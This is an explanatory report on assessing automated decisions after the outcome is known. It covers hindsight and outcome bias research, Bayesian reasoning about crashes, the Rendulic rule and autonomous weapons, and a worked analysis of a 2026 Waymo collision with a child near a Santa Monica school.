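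Rambachan, in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), works out when an assessor can detect mistakes by a decision-maker who has information the assessor lacks. A doctor who makes good use of unrecorded signs will test patients whose risk is above some threshold and not test those below it. If untested older patients turn out to have heart attacks more often than tested younger ones, no hidden sign could justify the doctor's choices, unless the costs or benefits of testing differ with age. Rambachan applied this kind of reasoning to New York City judges deciding whom to release before trial, and estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

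## Judging one decision after its outcome is known

Researchers can use the outcomes of thousands of patients to find doctors' mistakes, but a crash investigator usually has only one outcome. One outcome is weak evidence, and knowing it distorts people's judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable than it was, so an investigator with this bias would overestimate the chance that a child would step out from behind the parked van. Outcome bias makes people rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. An investigator might accept that the chance was only 1 in 10,000 and still blame the car for keeping its speed.

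### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. The students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students did not learn how the event ended, while others read an extra sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as true.

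Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Learning an outcome raised its average estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. The increase was proportionally largest for unlikely outcomes, which is worrying for anyone judging a rare crash.

Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked them to guess how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, which is close to an investigator's task, the estimates were 8.7 points too high.

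The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the account, the British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated the sentence's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a child ran into the road may give great weight to a scooter by the kerb, which would otherwise have seemed trivial.

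FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. But the case for hindsight bias rests on many studies. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, cites reviews of 122 and 95 studies, which described the average effect as small, or small to medium.

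A modest bias can change many verdicts when the evidence is close to a legal threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that had built a drawbridge. An operator on duty in winter could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

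One group of students heard testimony at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator and before any flood. The others heard nearly the same testimony at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In the planning hearing, 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. In the trial, 58 percent held the city liable for not hiring one, although the judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

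A flood provides some evidence about the real risk. If someone thought the annual chance was equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, a flood in the first winter should make them 75 percent sure that it was 15. But the students had to judge what the city could have known, and they had the same evidence as the planners, so the flood was no reason to change their answer. The experiment had other limitations. The students decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and a trial may make people think more about blame than a planning hearing does.

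### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether the outcome of a decision affects people's judgments of it even when they know the odds. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but killed 8 percent of patients. Twenty students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

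Baron and Hershey interviewed eight of the students afterwards, and seven said that they should not take the outcome into account. Four said that they had not done so, but all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments used gambles, so that nobody could suspect the decision-maker of having extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated taking the $200 more highly if they learned that he would have lost the gamble.

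The first of these experiments was very small, and many students remembered their answer to one version of a case and gave the same answer to the other. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and had each person rate only one version. They again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) reports a study in which 112 anaesthetists reviewed the care in 21 cases where a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

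Some of that difference may have been reasonable. A case summary leaves things out, and a reviewer could take a permanent injury as a sign that the care was worse than the summary suggested. The roulette experiment is therefore better evidence that knowing the outcome leads people to make a mistake, while the anaesthetists' reviews better show how much the outcome might affect a real inquiry.

### When an outcome is evidence

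Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argue that an outcome can be a valid sign of a decision's quality if the decision-maker had, or should have had, more information than the person judging it. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, calls this the "rational twin" of hindsight bias. He argues that an outcome can be used to judge what someone else knew if that person may have been able to know the risk and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. Both conditions can apply after a crash, because a neural network cannot explain what it detected and its manufacturer may not want to.

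The strength of an outcome as evidence about a decision depends on how much more likely the outcome is after a bad decision than after a good one. Suppose a driving system has a 10 percent chance of being faulty. A faulty system has a 1 percent chance of crashing in a given period, and a sound one has a 0.1 percent chance. Out of 10,000 such systems, 1,000 would be faulty and 10 of those would crash, while 9 of the 9,000 sound ones would crash. After one crash, the probability that the system is faulty is 10 in 19, or about 53 percent.

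A crash is a strong reason to investigate the system, but the system is still almost as likely to be sound as faulty. A period without a crash is much weaker evidence, since it lowers the probability of a fault only from 10 to 9.9 percent.

Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that Hershey and Baron's argument was a probabilistic version of a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent. Here, the fallacy would be to reason that because faulty systems crash and this system crashed, it must be faulty. The calculation above avoids this mistake by also counting the sound systems that crash.

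The kind of crash also affects how strongly it suggests a fault. *Hindsight Evidence* compares two bad outcomes of surgery, a sponge left inside the patient and a heart attack. The heart attack may do more harm, but the sponge is much stronger evidence of negligence because careful surgeons almost never leave one behind. A legal doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer negligence from accidents of this kind. Driving into a parked fire engine in clear daylight might be 100 times more likely for a faulty car than for a sound one, while hitting a child who runs out from behind a van might be only twice as likely.

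The table shows the probability of a fault after a crash, for different kinds of crash and different probabilities beforehand.

| Probability of a fault before considering the crash | Crash twice as likely with a fault | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

The starting probability must not already take the crash into account. Suppose an investigator starts from 50 percent because half of the crashed cars they have examined were faulty. That figure already reflects the crash, so multiplying the odds by 10 would count the crash twice and raise the probability of a fault to 91 percent.

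The table also shows why the outcome matters less as the records improve. If an inspection of the software and logs reduces the probability of a fault from 10 to 0.1 percent, a crash that is 10 times more likely with a fault than without one raises that probability only to 1 percent. If the inspection rules out a fault completely, the probability is zero and the crash cannot raise it.

A complete record of a single decision would include the information the system had, how it reached the decision, and the policy it was following. An assessor with this record can calculate whether the decision was right without knowing the outcome. For example, if the record shows that a self-driving car had no sign of a child and correctly estimated the chance of one at 1 in 10,000 from its information, keeping its speed was right even if it then hit a child.

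The collision could still be a reason to check the estimate. If there was a 10 percent chance that the true figure for such streets was 6 in 10,000, one child stepping out would raise that chance to 40 percent. The manufacturer should then investigate the estimate, even if the car had no way of knowing it might be wrong.

Few records are this complete, and those of the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were not. When a record is incomplete, the outcome is still useful evidence about what is missing, and an assessor who ignored it would help manufacturers benefit from keeping poor records.

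### The law on hindsight

Judges disagree about whether to consider outcomes. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. A majority of the appeals court held that the jury should not hear that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it. The dissenting judges thought this evidence could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

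The dissenters were right that the fact was relevant, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun. The majority's rule makes sense only if jurors would give the fact too much weight. If a camera had recorded the movement clearly, the jury would have had little need to infer it from the man being unarmed, and automated vehicles often have such a recording.

The law of war's main protection against hindsight is the Rendulic rule. In its modern form, it requires courts to judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) explains the rule's origin. Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army that retreated through northern Norway in 1944, destroying homes and forcing the inhabitants to leave. He claimed this was necessary to slow a Soviet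 advance, which never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charges over this destruction because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

The rule excuses a mistake only if the commander's belief was both honest and reasonable. Commanders have a duty to seek and verify information before an attack, so one who fails to check whether a building is a hospital cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

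Rendulic's own case is a poor example of the rule. According to the historians whose work the Lieber Institute summarises, he thought some destruction was necessary but probably did not think it necessary to devastate the whole region. The Nazi administrator of Norway proposed the wider devastation, and Hitler approved it. The tribunal largely accepted Rendulic's account without examining what he knew about each place at each time. A rule against hindsight can therefore protect someone who invents a justification afterwards, unless the court has good evidence of what that person believed at the time. For the same reason, an investigator should prefer a car's original logs to its manufacturer's later explanation.

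The rule is harder to apply to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the rule sets different standards for people with different information. A soldier in a trench may be able to see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, while a helicopter pilot cannot. The article argues that a weapon that cannot make every such distinction can still be lawful, depending on where and how commanders use it.

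This is reasonable when the commander understands the weapon's limits. But engineers may have set its rule for recognising targets years earlier, without knowing where anyone would use it. Suppose a drone correctly identifies 95 percent of tanks but mistakes 2 percent of construction vehicles for tanks. On a test range with equal numbers of both, 98 percent of the vehicles it identifies as tanks are tanks. In a town with 50 construction vehicles for every tank, only 49 percent are.

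If the drone then destroys an excavator, the engineers can say they did not know about the town, and the commander can say nobody mentioned the 2 percent error rate. Both may be telling the truth. A court would have to apply the rule to both, asking whether the engineers should have reported the error rate and whether the commander should have asked for it. The court could assess only whether the drone's response was reasonable given its sensor data, because the drone has no honest or dishonest belief.

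Judging each weapon by the information available to it could also reward a military for using poor sensors. The duty to take every feasible precaution limits this problem, because it covers the choice of weapon. A commander who could have sent a drone with a better camera would need a good reason for not doing so.

### Safeguards for reviewers

The most direct safeguard is to hide the outcome. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises having an independent panel assess the process of care without knowing what happened to the patient. *Hindsight Evidence* cites a study in which researchers asked people whether a therapist had been negligent in dealing with a dangerous patient. When they read that the patient had later become violent, 24 percent said yes, compared with 9 percent when the case description left out the outcome and 6 percent when they read that there had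 been no violence.

Hiding the outcome is difficult because people rarely hold an inquiry into something that went well. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the harm, but the jurors would probably still guess that an accident had happened.

Reviewers will find it harder to guess how a case ended if it is mixed with similar cases that ended well. After a collision beside a parked van, investigators could collect 19 recordings of the same software passing similar vans without incident. They would cut these and the collision recording at the moment when the car had to choose its speed, and ask reviewers what it should have done in each. A second group could review the same 20 recordings with the endings included, and the difference between the groups' verdicts would show how much knowing the outcome affected them.

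This method has two weaknesses. Reviewers may recognise a crash that was in the news, and whoever prepares the files may include details that seem important only because of the outcome, as Fischhoff's students might have done with the officers' caution. Investigators can reduce the second problem by using the same list of data for every case.

If investigators use a language model as a reviewer, they can test it as the anaesthetists were tested, by changing the ending and comparing its verdicts. Starting a new session for each version prevents the model from copying its earlier answer. But its training data may include accounts of a famous crash, in which case removing the ending from the file would not hide the outcome from the model.

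Warnings about hindsight are a much weaker safeguard. In a third version of the drawbridge experiment, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. These students held the city liable 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent without the warning. Kamin and Rachlinski note that more successful methods required people to write down why something else might have happened. This reduced the bias in some earlier studies but did not eliminate it.

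Recording probabilities before the outcome is known prevents people from misremembering them. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. An automated system can log its probabilities as it acts.

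Knowing the probabilities also seems to protect people's estimates from hindsight bias, but not their judgments of the decision. *Hindsight Evidence* cites an experiment in which people could calculate the odds with confidence, and learning the outcome did not change their estimates. The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew the exact odds of the gamble but still thought less of the decision when the man lost. So even an investigator with perfect logs needs a rule for turning probabilities and consequences into a verdict, and should choose it before learning the outcome.

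### Where to start the clock

Counterfactual simulation replays a recorded event with one element changed, such as the driver or the speed. It can show whether a different action would have led to a better result, but the answer depends on when the simulated decision-maker starts to respond.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the aircraft on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB used a flight simulator to test whether he could have reached a runway instead.

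The pilots in the simulator knew what was going to happen, turned towards an airport immediately, and landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable runs. When the investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt to return to LaGuardia failed. The immediate turn was close to a clairvoyant benchmark, because no real crew could have understood the situation at once.

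The NTSB made only one run with the delay, so that run is weak evidence of exactly how long Sullenberger had. But his decision looks right even without it. Pilots who knew about the engine failure in advance still missed the runway in almost half of their attempts, and a real miss could have meant crashing into a crowded city.

A simulation of an automated car needs to allow for the time the software takes to process its data, just as a driver model needs a realistic response time. Otherwise, investigators may blame the car for failing to do something impossible.

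The opposite error is to call a crash unavoidable because the analysis starts too late. In Tempe, the radar on Uber's car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software placed her in the car's lane only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Even if the car had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. An investigator who considered only those last 1.2 seconds could conclude that braking could not have stopped the car in time.

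Starting the assessment late also hides any failure to slow down before a hazard appears. Waymo's NIEON model has this problem because it takes over at the speed the car had already chosen. Investigators should check each of the car's decision points in turn. Simply starting as early as possible would not work, because almost any collision would have been avoided if the car had set off a minute later. The dispute over the Santa Monica collision is largely about when the car first had reason to slow down.

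## Worked assessment: the Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. Waymo argued that an attentive person would have hit her much harder. Critics replied that a careful person would already have been driving more slowly. The two sides agree on most of the facts, so they mainly disagree about which of the car's decisions to judge.

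### What happened on 24th Street

The most detailed public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March that draws on video from a school security camera and from the taxi. The empty taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street when it turned left and drove north on 24th Street at about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The taxi, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

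The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. Before the NTSB published that location, College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026) had concluded from a visit to the area that the car was speeding, because the limit in front of the school drops to 15 mph "when children are present". The car was not speeding at the point of impact. Newton's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* suggests that it probably was speeding moments earlier, inside the slower zone. The published figures don't establish this, though it is possible. A car that left the slower zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within 9 metres with gentle acceleration of about 0.7 metres per second squared. This car had turned onto the street only about four vehicle lengths before the collision, so it may well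 have been gaining speed. A second-by-second record of its speed would show whether it exceeded 15 mph in the slower zone.

Santa Monica police said the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That matters little to an assessment of the car, because children near schools often cross in the wrong place and a competent driver allows for it.

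### What the car could have known

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened the agency's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the vicinity. It does not give their positions, and some may have been around the corner on Pearl Street. But the car had just stopped there to let out its passenger, so its information set almost certainly included the school, the time and the drop-off traffic, all of which were still relevant after it turned left.

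The two agencies give different descriptions of the vehicle that hid the girl. NHTSA called it a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB said it was in the queue for the stop sign. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), mentions only vehicles stopped in the opposing lane. A double-parked car outside a school is a fairly strong sign that someone is about to get out, more so than a car queuing at a stop sign, although parents in a hurry may let their children out in a queue, as happened here.

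The taxi probably could not detect the girl until she stepped out from behind the Suburban. She left her vehicle on the side away from the taxi, and the Suburban stood between them as the taxi approached. Waymo says the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge. A camera might still have recorded the door opening, or part of her through a window, in which case the software missed a warning in its data. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, suggested in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that Waymo should release the video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

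Waymo also had experience of blocked views. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* lists three collisions from 2023 and 2024 in which another vehicle hid a road user from a Waymo car: a car behind a city bus, a cyclist behind a delivery truck, and a turning car behind an SUV. None involved a child or a school, but they gave the company a reason to expect that a large stopped vehicle might be hiding someone.

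### Two moments to start the clock

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the girl, while a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of the speed, so the modelled human would have hit her with more than five times the energy. Waymo did not publish the response time or braking it assumed to calculate the 14 mph figure. The comparison begins when the girl emerges, with the human already travelling at the car's speed.

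In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) objects to that starting point. He argues that a child coming out from between stopped vehicles is a normal event at school drop-off, and that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child was visible. He takes Waymo's comparison to be in the style of NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, which measures only the response to a conflict. He also told Axios that a careful driver might have chosen another route. This car had a passenger to drop off at the school, so it could have avoided the area only by refusing the trip, but it might have left by a different street.

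Koopman acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car had already adjusted its driving. He gives Waymo no credit for caution it has not claimed. That is sensible when reading a company's statement, but an assessor cannot treat Waymo's silence as evidence that the car ignored the school. Koopman also wrote before the NTSB reported the 25 mph limit. The car was travelling 8 mph below that limit, either because the software was limiting its speed as a precaution or because the car was still accelerating after the turn.

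Like Koopman, NHTSA begins its assessment before the emergency. The agency is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians. It will also examine how the system is meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact.

The table sets out the decisions in order. The times for the last two are estimates from the calculation below.

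| Decision point | Time before impact | What the car could still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the drop-off on Pearl Street | Not public | Its route, or a short wait |
| Turning onto 24th Street beside the queue | Several seconds | Its speed and its distance from the queue |
| Leaving the 15 mph zone | About 1.8 seconds | Whether to go faster than 15 mph |
| The girl begins to emerge | About 1.4 seconds | Braking or steering |

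Waymo's figures concern only the last row. Koopman's criticism concerns the others, so both could be right.

### An illustration of the impact speeds

A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on the approach speed, though Waymo has not released the data needed to reconstruct the collision. The calculation assumes that the car and the modelled human both approach at 17 mph, brake at a constant 7.6 metres per second squared (the maximum in the UN's fixed-delay model), and reach the girl at the same point on the road. It takes their impact speeds as exactly 6 and 14 mph, respectively.

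Braking from speed *v* to speed *w* at a rate *a* covers a distance of (*v*² − *w*²)/2*a*. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.3 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres. The human therefore starts braking 2.1 metres later, which at 17 mph is about 0.28 seconds, and this delay accounts for the whole difference between the two impact speeds.

If the human takes 1.0 second to respond, the girl must have emerged when the car was 8.8 metres away, and the car must have responded in 0.72 seconds. We can vary the approach speed while holding those values fixed.

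| Approach speed | Human who responds in 1.0 s | Car that responds in 0.72 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 16 mph | Hits her at 11 mph | Stops 0.3 m short |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 14 mph | Stops at about the point of impact | Stops 1.7 m short |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.6 m short | Stops 3.1 m short |

A human approaching at about 14 mph or less would have stopped in time. (Waymo's modelled human hits the child at the same speed, but this is a coincidence.) The result supports Koopman's argument that a slower driver with ordinary reactions could have done better than the car. But that driver would have had to go slower than even the 15 mph zone required, since someone going 15 mph would still have hit her at about 8 mph.

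The last column is more awkward for Waymo. At 6 mph the car needed only about another half a metre to stop, so with the same reactions it would have avoided her if it had been braking from 16 mph.

Calling 17 mph irrational and 16 mph fine on this basis would be hindsight, because the car had no way to predict that a child would emerge 8.8 metres ahead. It would have hit her at either speed if she had emerged 5 metres ahead, and could have stopped in time from both if the distance had been 10 metres.

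The next table changes one assumption at a time. In every row except the last, the human responds equally fast at all approach speeds.

| Assumption changed | Difference in start of braking | Fastest approach from which the human stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 s | 14.0 mph |
| Human responds in 0.6 s | 0.28 s | 13.1 mph |
| Human responds in 1.5 s | 0.28 s | 14.6 mph |
| Both brake at 6 m/s² | 0.35 s | 13.6 mph |
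| Both brake at 9 m/s² | 0.23 s | 14.3 mph |
| Modelled human hits her at 12 mph | 0.19 s | 14.8 mph |
| Modelled human hits her at 16 mph | 0.38 s | 13.0 mph |
| Cautious human, ready to brake, responds in 0.7 s | 0.28 s | 16.6 mph |

The response time matters less than one might expect, because the calculation works backwards from the 14 mph impact. A human who reacted more slowly could have hit her at that speed only if she had emerged farther away, and the extra distance also helps a driver who approaches more slowly. The last row instead keeps the distance at 8.8 metres and assumes the cautious driver reacts faster than the driver in Waymo's comparison, perhaps with a foot already over the brake. Whether careful people really respond faster beside a school queue therefore matters more than the exact braking rate.

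The girl's movement gives a rough check on the 1.0 second. If she ran 3 metres from the side of the Suburban to the point of impact at 3 metres per second, she was in view for 1 second. The car braked for 0.65 seconds of that, so it had about 0.35 seconds to respond. The corresponding response time for the human is 0.63 seconds. Those times would put the human's safe approach speed at about 13 mph. The 3 metres and her speed are guesses, but both could be measured from the video.

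The fixed point of impact is also a simplification. The girl had crossed most of the width of the car when its right side hit her, so a car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping. The calculation also leaves out steering and the time braking force takes to build up.

Some researchers allow no response time when they call a collision unavoidable. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to hazards that researchers insert into recorded scenes, counts a collision as unavoidable if constant braking of up to 8 metres per second squared from the car's initial speed cannot prevent it. Braking at that limit stops a car travelling at 17 mph in 3.6 metres, so the Santa Monica collision was avoidable by this definition if the girl emerged 8.8 metres ahead, even though no driver can brake instantly. Like NIEON, though, the definition takes the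 initial speed as given.

### Whether it was rational to slow down further

Critics can easily demand more caution after every collision. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) acknowledges that a standard defined only after a crash could never clear a machine. It argues that this objection to hindsight has little force here, because any experienced driver would have recognised beforehand that a school at drop-off time was risky. The cues do seem recognisable in advance, but that does not establish how much slower the car should have gone, and its speed of 17 mph may already have included some allowance for them.

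To decide that, an assessor has to compare the delay with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the car passes 30 metres of queue at 12 mph instead of 17. It takes about 1.6 seconds longer, but its stopping distance falls from 9.3 to 5.8 metres, assuming a response time of 0.72 seconds. If children are equally likely to emerge at any distance up to 9.3 metres ahead, the lower speed prevents about 38 percent of the collisions and makes most of the others less severe.

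Suppose also that preventing one collision with a child is worth 1,000 hours of delay, an invented and probably low figure. Slowing to 12 mph is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision at 17 mph is above about 1 in 830,000 per pass. If preventing one were worth only 100 hours, the threshold would be about 1 in 83,000. The taxi had no passenger to delay, but a slow taxi still holds up the traffic behind it and reaches its next customer later.

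No public figure shows whether the real chance is above either threshold. The relevant base rate is how often a child steps out when a car passes a queue near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles drove through a school zone, which would provide part of the denominator. But most of those trips may have been in the evening, at weekends or in the holidays. If only 2 percent were at drop-off or pick-up time, dividing by all of them would make the risk look 50 times smaller than it was.

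A single collision is also too little data to estimate the rate. If Waymo's cars had made 100,000 comparable passes with one collision, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. Both thresholds fall inside that range. Waymo could get a much better estimate by counting every child who stepped out in front of one of its cars, including those the car avoided easily.

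An assessor could also find out how fast careful people drive on 24th Street. Measuring car speeds there during a few weeks of drop-offs would show whether drivers usually pass the queue at 10 mph or at 20. The assessor would have to separate careful drivers from the rest, perhaps by asking driving examiners to drive the route without telling them why. Koopman's careful driver would be a realistic standard for this street if most of the examiners stayed below 14 mph, but stricter than how careful people drive if they drove at 17.

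Waymo could test whether the cues affected the car's speed by replaying the approach without the queue, or with the clock set to a Sunday night. If the planned speed did not change, the software had given those cues no weight. If it rose to 25 mph, the cues had lowered the car's speed, and the assessment would still have to determine whether they had lowered it enough.

### The records and the two investigations

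The evidence for such an assessment exists, but very little of it is public. Waymo responded to 12 requests for information from NHTSA, and the published copy leaves the answers blank. The questions cover how Waymo maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and what software changes it has made. NHTSA also asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's speed, its planned paths and the paths it predicted for other road users. Thirty seconds should be long enough to include the turn onto 24th Street. The agency also asked for anything else that influenced the car's decisions, which should cover whether the planner allowed for someone behind the Suburban.

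Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. The NTSB's investigation, HWY26FH008, is meant to determine the probable cause and may lead to safety recommendations. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed it as ongoing in April. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the board's reports usually take 12 to 24 months, so this one will probably appear between January 2027 and January 2028. The preliminary report does not contain the finding that Newton attributes to the board, that the car did not behave recklessly.

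NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, is a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of software. The agency can close it or upgrade it to a fuller analysis that may end in a recall. A separate NHTSA recall query from November 2026 concerns Waymo cars and school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

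The public evidence suggests that the car braked well. It slowed sharply once the girl appeared, and an attentive human at the same speed would plausibly have hit her harder, although both impact speeds come from Waymo. However, the evidence does not show that the collision was unavoidable, since a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented it.

Koopman has the stronger argument about the earlier choice of speed. The signs of risk were obvious, the car was empty, and slowing further would have taken less than two seconds. These facts justify NHTSA's question but don't answer it. Without the base rate, nobody can say how much of the harm was avoidable loss, and without the logs, nobody outside the investigations can tell why the car was doing 17 mph.

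## What many decisions show that one cannot

The Santa Monica investigators are examining a single collision, but cars running the same software make thousands of similar choices. A large set of these choices can reveal a fault that no single choice would. For some tests, an assessor needs to know only what the system did in each case and what turned out to be true.

### Testing choices for consistency

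The economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin developed tests of this kind for human decisions. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, showed that if an agent makes the best use of what it has perceived, nobody could improve its results by swapping one of its actions for another wherever it took that action. In symbols, for every action *a* that the agent takes and every alternative *b*,

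Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × [*L*(*b*, *s*) − *L*(*a*, *s*)] ≥ 0,

where *P*(*s* | *a*) is the share of cases with action *a* in which the true state was *s*, and *L* is the loss from an action in that state.

Suppose a diagnostic tool flags 200 of 1,000 patients for treatment. Of those, 60 (30 percent) are ill, and so are 32 (4 percent) of the other 800. A miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm.

- If the tool had flagged none of the 200, it would have avoided 140 false alarms and missed 60 more patients. That would have been better if *r* is below about 2.3.
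- If it had also flagged the other 800, it would have avoided 32 misses and raised 768 more false alarms. That would have been better if *r* is above 24.

The tool's behaviour is therefore rational only if a miss does between about 2.3 and 24 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table gives the total harm for three values of *r*, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of a miss | Tool's own choices | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
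|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 204 | 184 | 908 |
| 10 | 460 | 920 | 908 |
| 50 | 1,740 | 4,600 | 908 |

A hospital that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm would do better to treat everyone than to follow this tool, and the hospital can work this out without seeing the software.

An assessor can test a fleet of cars in the same way. Suppose that when the cars pass a parked van, a child steps out in 1 in 500 of the cases where they slow down and 1 in 5,000 of the cases where they keep their speed. The cars' behavior is rational only if the harm that slowing prevents when a child steps out is between 500 and 5,000 times as bad as the delay. In the parked-van example the ratio was 1,900, so the fleet would pass. If the harm were ten times greater, the ratio would be 19,000 and the fleet would fail, because the cars should also have slowed in the cases where they kept their speed.

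The test takes the information revealed by a system's choices as given, so a tool that ignored half of every X-ray could pass. In Wu and colleagues' terms, a system that passes has no optimization loss but could have any amount of belief loss.

The test also needs a lot of data. If the tool had flagged only 50 patients and 15 were ill, the true share could plausibly be from 19 to 44 percent, and the lower limit on *r* from 1.3 to 4.2. The assessor also has to know how many unflagged patients were ill, and hospitals often don't know this because nobody tested those patients.

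### Testing whether a system learned what it could

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) sets out a stricter condition for testing what a system learned as well as how it acted. The condition covers switches of attention as well as switches of action. Suppose a developer trains one version of a classifier for a hospital where a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, and a second version for a hospital where a miss is 20 times as bad. If the first version, with its cut-off adjusted, would serve the second hospital better than the second version does, the second version failed to learn something it could have learned.

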